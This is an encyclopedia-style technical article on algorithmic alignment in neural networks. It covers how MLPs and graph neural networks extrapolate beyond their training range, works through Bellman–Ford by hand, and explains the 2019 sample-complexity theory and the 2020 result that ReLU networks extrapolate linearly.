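# Algorithmic alignment: when neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

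## What it means for a network to extrapolate

Algorithmic alignment is the theory that a neural network learns an algorithm more easily from examples when the network's structure resembles the algorithm's. Researchers first used the theory to explain how many examples a task needs. They later applied it to the harder problem of predicting whether a trained network will still be right on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as larger numbers or bigger graphs.

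A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers. This process, called gradient descent, does not measure the error on any other input. People can add numbers far longer than any they practised on at school because they have learned a procedure that does not depend on length. A network that adds small numbers perfectly may not have learned such a procedure, and its score on small numbers cannot show whether it has.

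### Inside and outside the training data

Suppose the task is to learn a function g from examples, each an input x with its answer g(x). The *support* of the training distribution is the set of inputs that can occur in training, which is usually larger than the training set. If the inputs are random numbers between −3 and 3, the support is that whole interval, even if training uses only fifty of them. *Interpolation* means predicting g(x) for inputs inside the support, and *extrapolation* means predicting it for inputs outside.

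Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define a measure of success. Let f be the trained network, P a probability distribution over inputs outside the support, and ℓ a loss such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. The *extrapolation error* is the expected loss over P:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x), g(x))\,]$$

The choice of P matters greatly. Suppose the target is x², and a model matches it between −3 and 3 but follows the tangent line 6x − 9 for x > 3. Its error there is (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 49 at x = 10. A claim that a network extrapolates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how far and in which direction.

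The support can also have gaps. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes a result Marcus published in 1998, in which a simple network that learned to copy even numbers did not copy odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 but is outside the support. The network worked on binary digits, and every even number ends in 0, so the last output unit only had to produce a 0 during training. If the number were supplied as one real-valued input, 7 would merely fall in a narrow gap between training points. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, simulated networks on the same copying task and found that the representation of the input markedly affected extrapolation.

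An input with many parts, such as a graph, can leave the support in several ways. *Value extrapolation* involves numbers outside the training range, such as edge weights of 50 after training on weights up to 5. *Size extrapolation* involves more elements than any training input had. A graph may also have an unfamiliar *structure* at a familiar size and with familiar weights, such as dense connections after training on trees. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) similarly describes the problem as a move to graphs with a different size, degree (the number of connections at a node) or range of attributes. Xu's *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, a set of slides that shares the paper's title, lists physics tests that vary the mass or number of objects, and mathematics tests that vary the length of a problem or the range of its numbers. Success on one kind of change is only weak evidence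 of success on the others.

### Why approximation theorems do not settle it

The simplest networks are feedforward networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. In a *ReLU MLP* that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear. With a single input, its graph is a chain of straight segments, and if there is only one hidden layer, each unit in it adds at most one bend.

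Inside the training range, such a chain of straight segments can follow a curve closely. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units. The error was 0.399 with 5 training points and 0.052 with 150, although the number of bends the networks actually used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data improved the fit mainly by moving the bends to better places. Data from inside the interval cannot improve the placement of bends outside it, because a unit that computes max(0, x − 5), for example, outputs zero for every training input and so does not affect the training error.

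Universal approximation theorems do not guarantee that a large enough network will extrapolate correctly, because they only cover inputs in a bounded set. Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik and colleagues proved the classic versions in 1989, and later ones cover ReLU. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance, the theorems guarantee that some network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set. For example, suppose a second function equals x² between −3 and 3 and stays at 9 everywhere else. Both functions are continuous, and they are identical on that interval, so a network within 0.01 of one there is also within 0.01 of the other. At x = 10 the two functions differ by 91, but the theorem for the interval holds whether the network follows one of them there or neither.

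One could apply the theorem to a wider range, such as −100 to 100. It then guarantees that a good network for that range exists, but not that gradient descent will find it from examples between −3 and 3. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the wider range, such as 101. No ReLU network can match x² on the whole number line, because it has finitely many segments and the outermost ones continue as straight lines forever.

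The identity function, f(x) = x, poses no such obstacle, because two hidden units can represent it exactly as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but training can still fail to find it. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports an experiment in which MLPs with various nonlinear functions learned to reproduce numbers from −5 to 5 and were then tested on numbers from −20 to 20. Each measurement was an average over 100 models. The error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, failed consistently. Those with PReLU, a relative of ReLU whose slope on the negative side is adjustable, became close to linear in training and did somewhat better. Many of the architectures could in principle have represented the identity function, so they failed because of what they learned in training.

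### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. MLPs handle graphs awkwardly. An MLP takes a list of fixed length, so one built for six objects cannot accept a seventh. It may also have to learn separately about every order in which the same objects could be listed. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) illustrates this with the planets of a solar system. There are n! ways to order n planets, which is 3,628,800 for ten planets.

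A *graph neural network* (GNN) avoids both difficulties. It keeps a vector of numbers at each node and repeatedly updates that vector from the vectors of the node's neighbours. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, node u starts with its own features, and round k computes

$$h_u^{(k)} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, w_{(v,u)}\big)$$

Here N(u) is the set of neighbours of u, and w holds the features of an edge, such as its length. For each neighbour, a small MLP takes in the node's vector, the neighbour's vector and the edge between them, and produces a message. Such an MLP inside a larger structure is a *module*. Adding up the messages is the *aggregation* step. Some tasks need an answer at every node, and then the vectors after the last round K supply it. Others need one answer for the whole graph, and a *readout* combines the nodes:

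$$h_G = \mathrm{MLP}^{(K+1)}\Big(\sum_{u} h_u^{(K)}\Big)$$

A sum is the usual choice in both places, but a designer can also use an average, a maximum or a minimum. The operation only has to accept any number of inputs and give the same result whatever their order.

Because every node uses the same modules, a trained GNN can run on a graph of any size without alteration, but its answers may not be correct. After K rounds, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most K edges away, so a larger graph may need more rounds than training used. If each round has its own module, as the superscript k allows, there is no trained module for the extra rounds. Designers can avoid this by reusing a single module in every round. Sums over more neighbours can also produce larger numbers than any module received in training, and neither changing the number of rounds nor sharing a module between them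 prevents this.

### Bellman–Ford by hand

The theory's standard example is finding shortest paths with the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the distance from a source s to every node. It starts with 0 at s and infinity everywhere else, and repeats one update:

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in N(u)} \big(d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big)$$

The new estimate for u is the smallest sum of a neighbour's old estimate and the weight of the connecting edge. If N(u) contained only the other nodes, the estimate for s would change from 0 to infinity in the first step, since all its neighbours' estimates are still infinite. The usual fix is to give each node a zero-weight edge to itself, so that it can keep its old estimate.

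An example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and t, and two-way edges s–a of weight 2, s–b of weight 5, a–b of weight 1 and b–t of weight 3.

| After step | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In step 1 only the direct neighbours of s get finite values. In step 2 the value of b drops from 5 to 3, because the detour through a (2 + 1) is shorter than the direct edge from s (0 + 5). Node t also gets its first finite value in step 2, but this value is based on b's old estimate, so it is 5 + 3 = 8. In step 3 b's new estimate lowers t to 3 + 3 = 6. A fourth step changes nothing. After k steps each entry is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges, so t is 8 after two steps (the route s–b–t) and 6 after three (the route s–a–b–t).

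The update is structured like a GNN round, with a minimum in place of the sum, and later theory builds on this similarity. For now, the algorithm serves as a standard for full extrapolation. If every weight is multiplied by 100, the same three steps give 600 at t. If a thousand nodes are added or the edges are rewired, the rule stays the same and only the number of steps grows. With positive weights, that number never needs to exceed the number of nodes minus one.

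Bellman–Ford also shows how changing a graph's size can change the range of values a network must handle. With edge weights of at most 5, distances can reach 45 on a chain of 10 nodes and 495 on a chain of 100. Even if every edge weight in the longer chain lies within the training range, a network that imitates the algorithm would have to add numbers about ten times larger than any in training.

### The conflicting results before 2019

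MLPs had a poor record of extrapolation. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) traces the study of extrapolation in neural networks back to at least 1990, to work by Kramer and Leonard. Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, as early evidence that feedforward networks fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials.

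GNNs seemed to do much better. In *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a GNN to predict the motion of simulated bodies under gravity, balls bouncing in a box, and strings made of masses and springs. One ReLU MLP computes the effect of one object on another, the network sums the effects on each object, and a second ReLU MLP computes the object's velocity a millisecond later. They trained the network on 6 bodies, 6 balls or a string of 15 masses, and tested it on other numbers. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted velocity, along with the error from assuming that velocities stay constant and the error of a network trained on the test size.

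| Test system | Constant-velocity guess | Trained on the test size | Trained on the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| String of 5 masses | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 |
| String of 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 |

The network's error rose from 0.25 on six bodies to 7.8 on twelve. Training on twelve bodies only reduced it to 5.2, so most of the increase comes from the harder problem. On the smaller gravity and string systems, the transferred network outperformed one trained on those systems. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that larger systems expose a network to more interactions, which is plausible because six bodies form 30 ordered pairs and three form only 6. Shared modules explain only part of the transfer, since penalizing the size of the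 effects passed between the two MLPs also improved results on other numbers of objects.

In 2018 Battaglia and colleagues generalized the design in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* and demonstrated a single architecture on shortest paths, sorting and springs. Xu and colleagues cite this work as one of the reports of GNNs succeeding on graphs larger than those in training.

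The two sets of results conflict less directly than they appear to. Extrapolating a polynomial means handling new values, whereas the physics tests changed the number and arrangement of objects. The 2016 paper gives only one range for the randomly drawn masses in its gravity systems, 0.02 to 9 kg, and no separate range for the tests. It also didn't compare the GNN with a working MLP. Its MLP baseline scored 79 on six bodies, barely better than the 82 from assuming constant velocity, so it had failed even without having to extrapolate.

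The interaction network's success is still puzzling because its learned parts are themselves MLPs. In a system of twelve bodies, eleven forces act on each body, compared with five in training. The second MLP may well therefore receive sums outside its training range, where MLPs had failed on far simpler functions. The difference came either from how the modules were arranged or from the choice of what each one had to learn, but in 2018 no theory explained which.

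## 2019: algorithmic alignment as a measure of how much data a task needs

The first theory of why structure matters concerned how much training data a task needs, not extrapolation. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) asked why some networks learn a reasoning task from a moderate number of examples while others fail. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020 and has the same first author as the 2020 paper on extrapolation.

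It compares three ways of processing a set of objects, where a vector X_s describes each object s. An MLP receives all the vectors joined into one long list. A GNN treats the objects as nodes and connects every pair of them. *Deep Sets*, a design that Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler than a GNN:

$$y = \mathrm{MLP}_2\Big(\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{MLP}_1(X_s)\Big)$$

The first MLP processes one object at a time, and the second turns the sum of its outputs into an answer. To count the red objects in a scene, for example, the first MLP only has to output 1 for a red object and 0 for any other.

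### The same functions, different results

In principle, all three networks can represent the same functions. Deep Sets can approximate any continuous function of a set that does not depend on the order of the objects, if the number of objects and their features stay within fixed limits. A GNN can imitate Deep Sets if its message module uses only one of its two inputs. An MLP can imitate a GNN by computing every message in a separate block of units. This works only for a fixed number of objects, so Xu and colleagues construct one MLP for each size and a last layer that selects the right one.

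A lack of expressive power therefore cannot explain why one network does well on a task and another does badly. Xu and colleagues also tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so differences in test accuracy had to come from how well each network generalized.

### The definition

The theory measures the difficulty of a function by its *sample complexity*, a concept from Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learning algorithm 𝒜, here a network together with its training method, receives M examples drawn independently from a distribution D and produces a function f. The target g is (M, ε, δ)-learnable if

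$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \epsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In words, f is off by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of inputs. The sample complexity C(g, ε, δ) is the smallest M for which this holds.

Now take a network N with n modules N₁, …, Nₙ. Functions f₁, …, fₙ *generate* g for N if the network computes g once each fᵢ replaces the module Nᵢ. The network (M, ε, δ)-*algorithmically aligns* with g if such functions exist and there are learning algorithms 𝒜ᵢ for the modules with

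$$n \cdot \max_i \, C_{\mathcal{A}_i}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A small M means good alignment. If a network has three modules whose functions need 200, 500 and 4,000 examples, M is 3 × 4,000 = 12,000, so a single hard step makes the alignment poor however easy the others are. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, replaces this product with the sum of the three sample sizes, which gives 4,700.

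A plain MLP has one module, so its M is the sample complexity of the entire task. A GNN with K rounds and a readout has K + 1 modules however many nodes the graph has, because all nodes share the same modules.

The definition relates a network to a function g, and an algorithm for g affects it only through the choice of f₁, …, fₙ. Different algorithms for the same task can give very different values of M. Finding the smallest M is hard in general, and Xu and colleagues compare it to finding the shortest program that produces a given output. But any choice of these functions with an acceptable M gives a guarantee.

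### Why a loop is expensive for one MLP

To estimate what a single module needs, Xu and colleagues extend a theorem by Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It applies to a very wide MLP with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, and to targets that are sums of powers:

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j^{\top} x)^{p_j}$$

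Each exponent is either 1 or an even number. For a target with one output, the version that Xu and colleagues use is

$$C(g,\epsilon,\delta) = O\!\left(\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

For a target with m outputs, the bound uses the largest of the outputs' sums and replaces ε with ε/m and 1/δ with m/δ. The sum in the numerator measures how complicated the target is. For example, (x − y)² has a single term with α = 1, p = 2 and β = (1, −1). Since β has length √2, the sum is 2 × 1 × (√2)² = 4.

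A loop that squares a number between −1 and 1 ten times computes x¹⁰²⁴, for which the sum is 1,024. Each pass computes x², for which the sum is 2. A network with the loop built in only has to learn x². Even if each pass has its own module, the definition's factor n, here 10, raises the total only to 20. A single MLP also needs more data to learn loops over many objects, because it may need separate terms for every object or every pair.

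However, the formula gives only an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so fewer may be enough. The function x¹⁰²⁴ shows how large the difference can be. Its value is below 0.01 for more than 99% of the numbers between −1 and 1, so a network that always outputs 0 would satisfy the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.01 without seeing any examples. Proving that an MLP needs more data than a GNN would require a lower bound for the MLP, which Xu and colleagues do not give. Jegelka, a co-author of the paper, describes the result in her survey as a gap in upper bounds.

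### From the modules to the whole network

By the main theorem, if a network aligns with g for some M, then under three assumptions it learns g from M examples, with an error of O(ε) and a failure probability of O(δ).

The first assumption is *stability*. If the inputs in a module's training examples shift slightly, the function it learns changes by at most L₀ times the largest shift.

The second is *sequential training*. The modules learn one after another. Each takes the outputs of the earlier modules as its inputs, but its labels come from the correct functions. For Bellman–Ford, someone would have to supply the correct distances after every step. In the earlier example with four nodes, the labels for the second step would be 0, 2, 3 and 8.

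The third is that the learned modules are *Lipschitz*, meaning that each magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L₁.

The proof follows the error through the network. Suppose the inputs to a module are off by e. Passing wrong inputs to the trained module adds an error of at most L₁e, having trained it on wrong inputs adds at most L₀e, and the module's own learning error adds ε:

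$$e_{k+1} \le (L_0 + L_1)\,e_k + \epsilon$$

If L₀ + L₁ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the error can be 0.01 after one module, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After ten it can reach 10.23, not counting the errors that add up when the network sums many messages. The theorem treats the effects of both depth and the number of objects as part of the constant in O(ε). That is valid for a fixed network and a fixed limit on the number of objects, but for a long algorithm the guarantee can be too weak to be useful.

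Sequential training is the least realistic assumption. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues followed the usual practice of training all modules at once from the final answers alone, and they left the analysis of that case to future work. The theorem therefore does not cover the networks they tested. Training of this kind also may not produce the intended algorithm. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an "algorithmic alignment gap", meaning that even when a designer derives an architecture from an algorithm, the trained weights may not implement that algorithm.

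### A sum over pairs

Xu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a set of ℓ numbers and the target

$$g(S) = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2$$

In a GNN with one round, the message module learns (x − y)² and the architecture sums the results. The sum in the module's bound is 4 for any number of objects ℓ. An MLP that reads the entire list needs a separate term for each ordered pair, and each term contributes 4. With 25 objects there are 600 ordered pairs, so the sum in the MLP's bound is 2,400. Xu and colleagues conclude that the MLP's bound is O(ℓ²) times larger than the GNN's.

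The exponent is less certain than the general idea. In the theorem by Arora and colleagues, the sum is an upper bound on the square root of the quantity that determines the number of examples. The bound on the number of examples should therefore use the square of the sum, which would make the ratio ℓ⁴.

Accumulated error can also reduce the GNN's advantage. The GNN adds up ℓ² messages, and if each is off by ε in the same direction, the total is off by ℓ²ε. The proof assumes that the MLP's errors accumulate in the same way, although the bound for a single MLP already limits its error on the total. If both networks must reach the same final accuracy, the message module has to be ℓ² times more accurate in the worst case. Because the bound grows with 1/ε², this raises the GNN's bound by a factor of ℓ⁴, enough to cancel the advantage even when the MLP's sum enters squared. However, every set of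 ℓ objects contains about ℓ² pairs from which the message module can learn, and the theorem does not account for these. The corollary shows convincingly that the GNN's module has a simpler function to learn, but it is much weaker as an estimate of how many examples the two networks need.

### Dynamic programming as the common form

Why did GNNs do well on tasks as different as physics and questions about images? Xu and colleagues argue that these tasks share the form of *dynamic programming*, a method that builds the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller problems:

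$$\text{Answer}[k][i] = \text{Update}\big(\{\text{Answer}[k-1][j] : j = 1, \dots, n\}\big)$$

In a GNN, the vector of node i after round k takes the place of Answer[k][i], and message passing takes the place of the update. A GNN with enough rounds should therefore learn any such algorithm from few examples if the update is simple. Bellman–Ford is one case. Pretty-CLEVR, a set of image questions that ask where one ends up after K jumps from an object to its closest neighbour, is another, because the answer for K jumps follows from the answers for K − 1.

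A dynamic program can simulate physics by repeatedly computing the next moment at which a force changes and moving all objects forward to that moment. If no object collides more than once between two frames, one round is enough. This fits the success of the interaction network, a 2016 physics model by Battaglia and colleagues that has only one round.

The match is looser than the formula suggests, because the GNNs in the 2019 experiments sum their messages, whereas Bellman–Ford takes a minimum. A sum can approximate a maximum if the modules learn exponentials and logarithms. For example, log(e³ + e⁵) is about 5.13, close to the larger number, 5. Reversing the signs approximates a minimum instead. Such modules satisfy the 2019 definition because they are easy to learn within a limited range, but a stricter version from 2020 allows only linear modules.

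Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, note that the 2019 paper mentions the general connection between GNNs and dynamic programming only in passing and demonstrates it for one algorithm, Bellman–Ford. They describe a dynamic program as a computation on a graph whose nodes are the subproblems. The algorithm finds the relevant subproblems, scores each one and combines the scores. In Bellman–Ford the subproblems are the nodes of the input graph, which makes the match with a GNN unusually direct. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) still described the exact link as not fully formalized.

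### Four experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on four tasks of increasing complexity.

| Task | Objects in each example | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum value difference | 25 treasures | 50,000 | MLP 9%, Deep Sets 96%, MLP on sorted treasures 100% |
| Colours of the furthest pair | 25 treasures | 60,000 | Deep Sets 21%, GNN over 90% |
| Shortest-path game | a player and 10 monsters | 200,000 | GNN with four rounds 94%, with seven rounds 95% |
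| Subset sum | 6 integers | 40,000 | exhaustive-search network 98% |

In the first task, each treasure has a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100, and the answer is the highest value minus the lowest. The MLP's 9% is no better than always answering 97, which is the most common difference among 25 random values and occurs in about 9% of cases. Once the treasures were sorted by value, the network only had to subtract the first value from the last, and the same kind of network solved the task perfectly. This is good evidence for the theory, because only the difficulty of the function that the MLP had to learn had changed.

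The second task asks for the colours of the two treasures that lie furthest apart, so the answer depends on pairs of treasures. A network that always gave the same two different colours would be right about 6% of the time. Deep Sets reached 21%, perhaps because treasures near the edge of the space are often in the furthest pair, and a network can recognize edge treasures one at a time.

To explain this failure, Xu and colleagues prove that if g(x, y) is zero exactly when x = y, as a distance is, then no function f satisfies g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Setting y = x gives f(x) = 0 for every x, which would make g zero everywhere. But Deep Sets applies a second MLP after the sum, and the proof does not take that into account. The squared difference also meets the condition, and yet

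$$(x-y)^2 = 2(x^2+y^2) - (x+y)^2$$

so Deep Sets can compute it with two easy modules. The first outputs x and x² for each number, and the second combines the two totals. The same trick works for the sum over all pairs in the corollary. The evidence that Deep Sets struggles with the furthest pair is therefore the experiment, since the proof does not rule out an easy solution.

The shortest-path game was the main test of dynamic programming. A player at level 0 must defeat a target monster, and may first fight others as long as each is stronger than the last. The cost of a fight is the distance to the monster times the difference in level. Fighting a level-4 monster eight steps away has a cost of 8 × 4 = 32, but beating a level-2 monster halfway there first reduces the total to 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16. The networks had to learn this cost rule as well as how to find the lowest total. Only GNNs with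 at least four rounds generalized well. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 examples, the accuracy of the GNN with four rounds rose by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets.

Ordinary Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds for this game, but the network succeeded with four. Xu and colleagues explain this with a faster algorithm that computes distances from the start and distances to the target side by side. After k rounds it tries every possible meeting point, so it finds paths of up to 2k steps. The definition permits this explanation because it does not specify which algorithm a network must match. But this also makes the theory harder to refute, because when a network succeeds with fewer rounds than expected, there may always be a cleverer algorithm that it matches.

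### Subset sum

The last task, subset sum, was to decide whether some of six given integers add up to 0. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Xu and colleagues argue that dynamic programming cannot solve NP-hard problems, and that a GNN therefore cannot learn subset sum from a reasonable amount of data.

Neural Exhaustive Search, a network built for the task, goes through all 63 non-empty subsets. For each subset, a recurrent network (one that reads its inputs one at a time) and an MLP predict whether the numbers add up to 0. The network then takes the maximum over all subsets, and a final MLP gives the answer. It reached 98% accuracy, and the other networks did much worse. The answer was yes for half of the examples, so guessing would score 50%.

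The statement about dynamic programming is too strong. A well-known dynamic program solves subset sum by keeping a table of all the sums that the numbers so far can make. For the numbers 3, −5 and 2, the table contains 3 after the first number, then 3, −5 and −2 after the second. Adding 2 to −2 gives 0, so some subset sums to 0. The integers in the experiment lay between −200 and 200, so any sum of six of them lies between −1,200 and 1,200, and the program needs a table of 2,401 entries and six passes.

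This algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time grows with the size of the numbers. That size can be exponential in their number of digits, so the algorithm does not contradict the problem's NP-hardness. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with input size and does not determine how many examples a network needs for the case of six numbers.

Dudzik and Veličković's description suggests a better explanation for the GNN's failure, which is that its nodes did not match the dynamic program's subproblems. The subproblems are the possible sums, but the GNN in the experiment had one node for each of the six numbers. The connections between sums also depend on the input. For example, the number 3 links every sum t to t + 3. The experiment thus shows that a GNN over the six numbers is a poor match for the task, but it does not show that dynamic programming is a poor match.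 Other researchers have since studied whether networks can learn the similar dynamic program for the knapsack problem.

### Only for familiar inputs

Under the PAC condition, test inputs come from the same distribution D as the training examples, so the 2019 theorem guarantees nothing outside the support of D. The four experiments did not test extrapolation either, because the test sets used the same number of objects and the same ranges of values as the training sets. Jegelka's survey discusses the 2019 theorem under generalization within the training distribution, separately from extrapolation. Others use the term "algorithmic alignment" more broadly. Numeroso, for example, describes it as the capacity of some architectures to learn reasoning tasks and also to extrapolate on them.

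A small independent study shows that a network can learn a task from fewer examples and still be unable to handle larger inputs. In *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment*, Li and Littman (2021) trained a GNN and an MLP to rank the positions in a grid world by their value to an agent moving through it. The standard solution is value iteration, which is related to Bellman–Ford. On an 8 × 8 grid, the GNN reached good accuracy with fewer examples while the MLP failed, which is consistent with the theorem. But their GNN joins the vectors of all positions into one long list before its final MLP, so after training on an 8 × 8 grid it cannot accept a 9 × 9 one.

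The definition also does not distinguish a module that has learned the right rule from one that matches it only on inputs like those in training. Two target functions that differ only outside the support of D, such as x² and a function that equals x² within the training range but stays at 9 beyond it, produce the same training examples and the same test results under D, so they have the same sample complexity and a network aligns equally well with either.

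## 2020: why ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside their data

How a trained network behaves outside its training range depends on what its units do there. The simplest case is a ReLU MLP with one input and one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i)$$

Unit i bends the graph at x = −b_i/w_i. On one side of the bend it outputs zero, and on the other side it is active and adds a_i·w_i to the slope. To the right of the last bend, no unit switches on or off, so the slope stays at the sum of a_i·w_i over the active units.

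Suppose such a network has learned y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and its last bend lies just inside that range. If it continues along the tangent at 1, y = 2x − 1, it predicts 9 at x = 5, where the correct value is 25. If its last segment instead passes through the correct values at 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1.8 and the prediction is 8.2.

This argument assumes that no bend lies beyond 1, which the formula does not guarantee. If the w_i and b_i are initialized independently from a standard normal distribution, a quarter of the bends lie to the right of 1 and about 3% lie to the right of 10. A finite ReLU network always becomes straight eventually, but its last bend could be far from the data. Saying more requires knowing what gradient descent does to the units whose bends lie beyond 1.

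### Very wide networks

Xu and colleagues answered this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for the *neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime*, an idealization based on 2018 work by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. It assumes an infinitely wide network that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Some 2026 proofs about executing algorithms exactly use the same idealization.

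Each weight in such a network changes only infinitesimally during training, but together the changes are enough to fit the data. The bends therefore stay at their random initial positions, whereas they moved in the small networks that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x².

Because the weights move so little, the output depends on their changes in a linear way, through its derivatives. Consider a unit with input weights w and output weight a. If the unit is active at an input x, the derivative of the network's output with respect to a is w·x, and the derivative with respect to w is a·x. If the unit is inactive, both are zero. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) multiplies the derivatives at two inputs and averages over all random units. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms, and up to a constant factor,

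$$K(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\;\frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. If they point in opposite directions, K is zero, because no unit is active for both. To include biases, one appends a constant 1 to every input and treats the bias as the weight of that extra entry.

A network trained to convergence in this regime computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

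with the coefficients α_i chosen so that f matches every training label. Among all the functions that fit the data, this is the one that needs the smallest total change in the weights, which mathematicians call the minimum-norm solution. Strictly speaking, the formula gives the average over random starts. A single network also keeps a remnant of its initial random function, which appears as an extra term in the version of the formula that Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use.

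With only a few examples, the prediction is simple enough to work out by hand. For a network with biases trained on x² at the three points −1, 0 and 1, the coefficients are 1.50, −2.73 and 1.50, and the predictions to the right of the data are as follows.

| x | True value of x² | Infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.13 |

The average slope is 0.767 between 1 and 2 and 0.787 between 2 and 5, and it approaches 0.795 far out. The network is therefore almost straight from the edge of the data, even though infinitely many of its units bend beyond that edge. Its slope there is lower than that of the tangent at 1, which is 2, and that of the line through the last two training points, which is 1.

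### The theorem on linear extrapolation

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues generalizes this behaviour to any number of inputs and any training set. It concerns a two-layer ReLU MLP (one hidden layer and an output layer) trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Choose a direction v and move away from the origin along it, so that the input is tv for growing t. Then for any step h > 0,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

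Here β_v is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so its error shrinks as O(1/t).

The proof tracks which random units are active along the ray. Training fixes each unit's coefficient in the minimum-norm solution, so the coefficients stay the same along the ray while the set of active units can change. With the bias entry included, the unit with weights w is active at tv if w·(tv, 1) ≥ 0. For t > 0, dividing by t gives the equivalent condition w·(v, 1/t) ≥ 0. As t grows, (v, 1/t) approaches (v, 0), and the set of active units approaches a fixed set.

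The units that have yet to switch on or off have weight vectors in the gap between the two conditions. The angle of the gap is arctan(1/t), which is less than 1/t. About 3.2% of all units have yet to switch at t = 10, and only 0.3% at t = 100. The effect of late switching on the slope also vanishes as t grows. Units that switch later multiply larger inputs, but the share of units that switch between t and t + h is of order h/(t(t + h)), which falls faster than the inputs grow.

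A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become straight in any direction, but this doesn't show how soon. The argument also doesn't cover an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many bends. Theorem 1 gives a rate, but the constants in it depend on the data and the direction, and Xu and colleagues do not calculate them. If a constant is large, the network could curve for a long way outside the data. The evidence that real networks become straight almost immediately therefore comes from experiments.

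### How straight the networks were

Xu and colleagues trained MLPs on four simple nonlinear functions. They varied the function, the training and test ranges, the depth (two or four layers), the width (64 to 512 units), the initialization, the learning rate and the batch size. For each of more than 2,000 combinations, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training support and going out ten times as far as the training range. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line.

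The main text of the paper gives R² as always greater than 0.99, but the appendix gives the more careful figure of more than 96% of values above 0.99.

R² can be high over such a long stretch even when a function is curved. The function x², sampled evenly from 1 to 11, has an R² of about 0.96 with its best-fitting line, and √x has about 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 is just strict enough to separate the networks from the curves they were learning, but a clearly curved function could have a value slightly below it. The result is still strong, because it covers ordinary finite networks and networks with four layers, to which the theorem does not apply.

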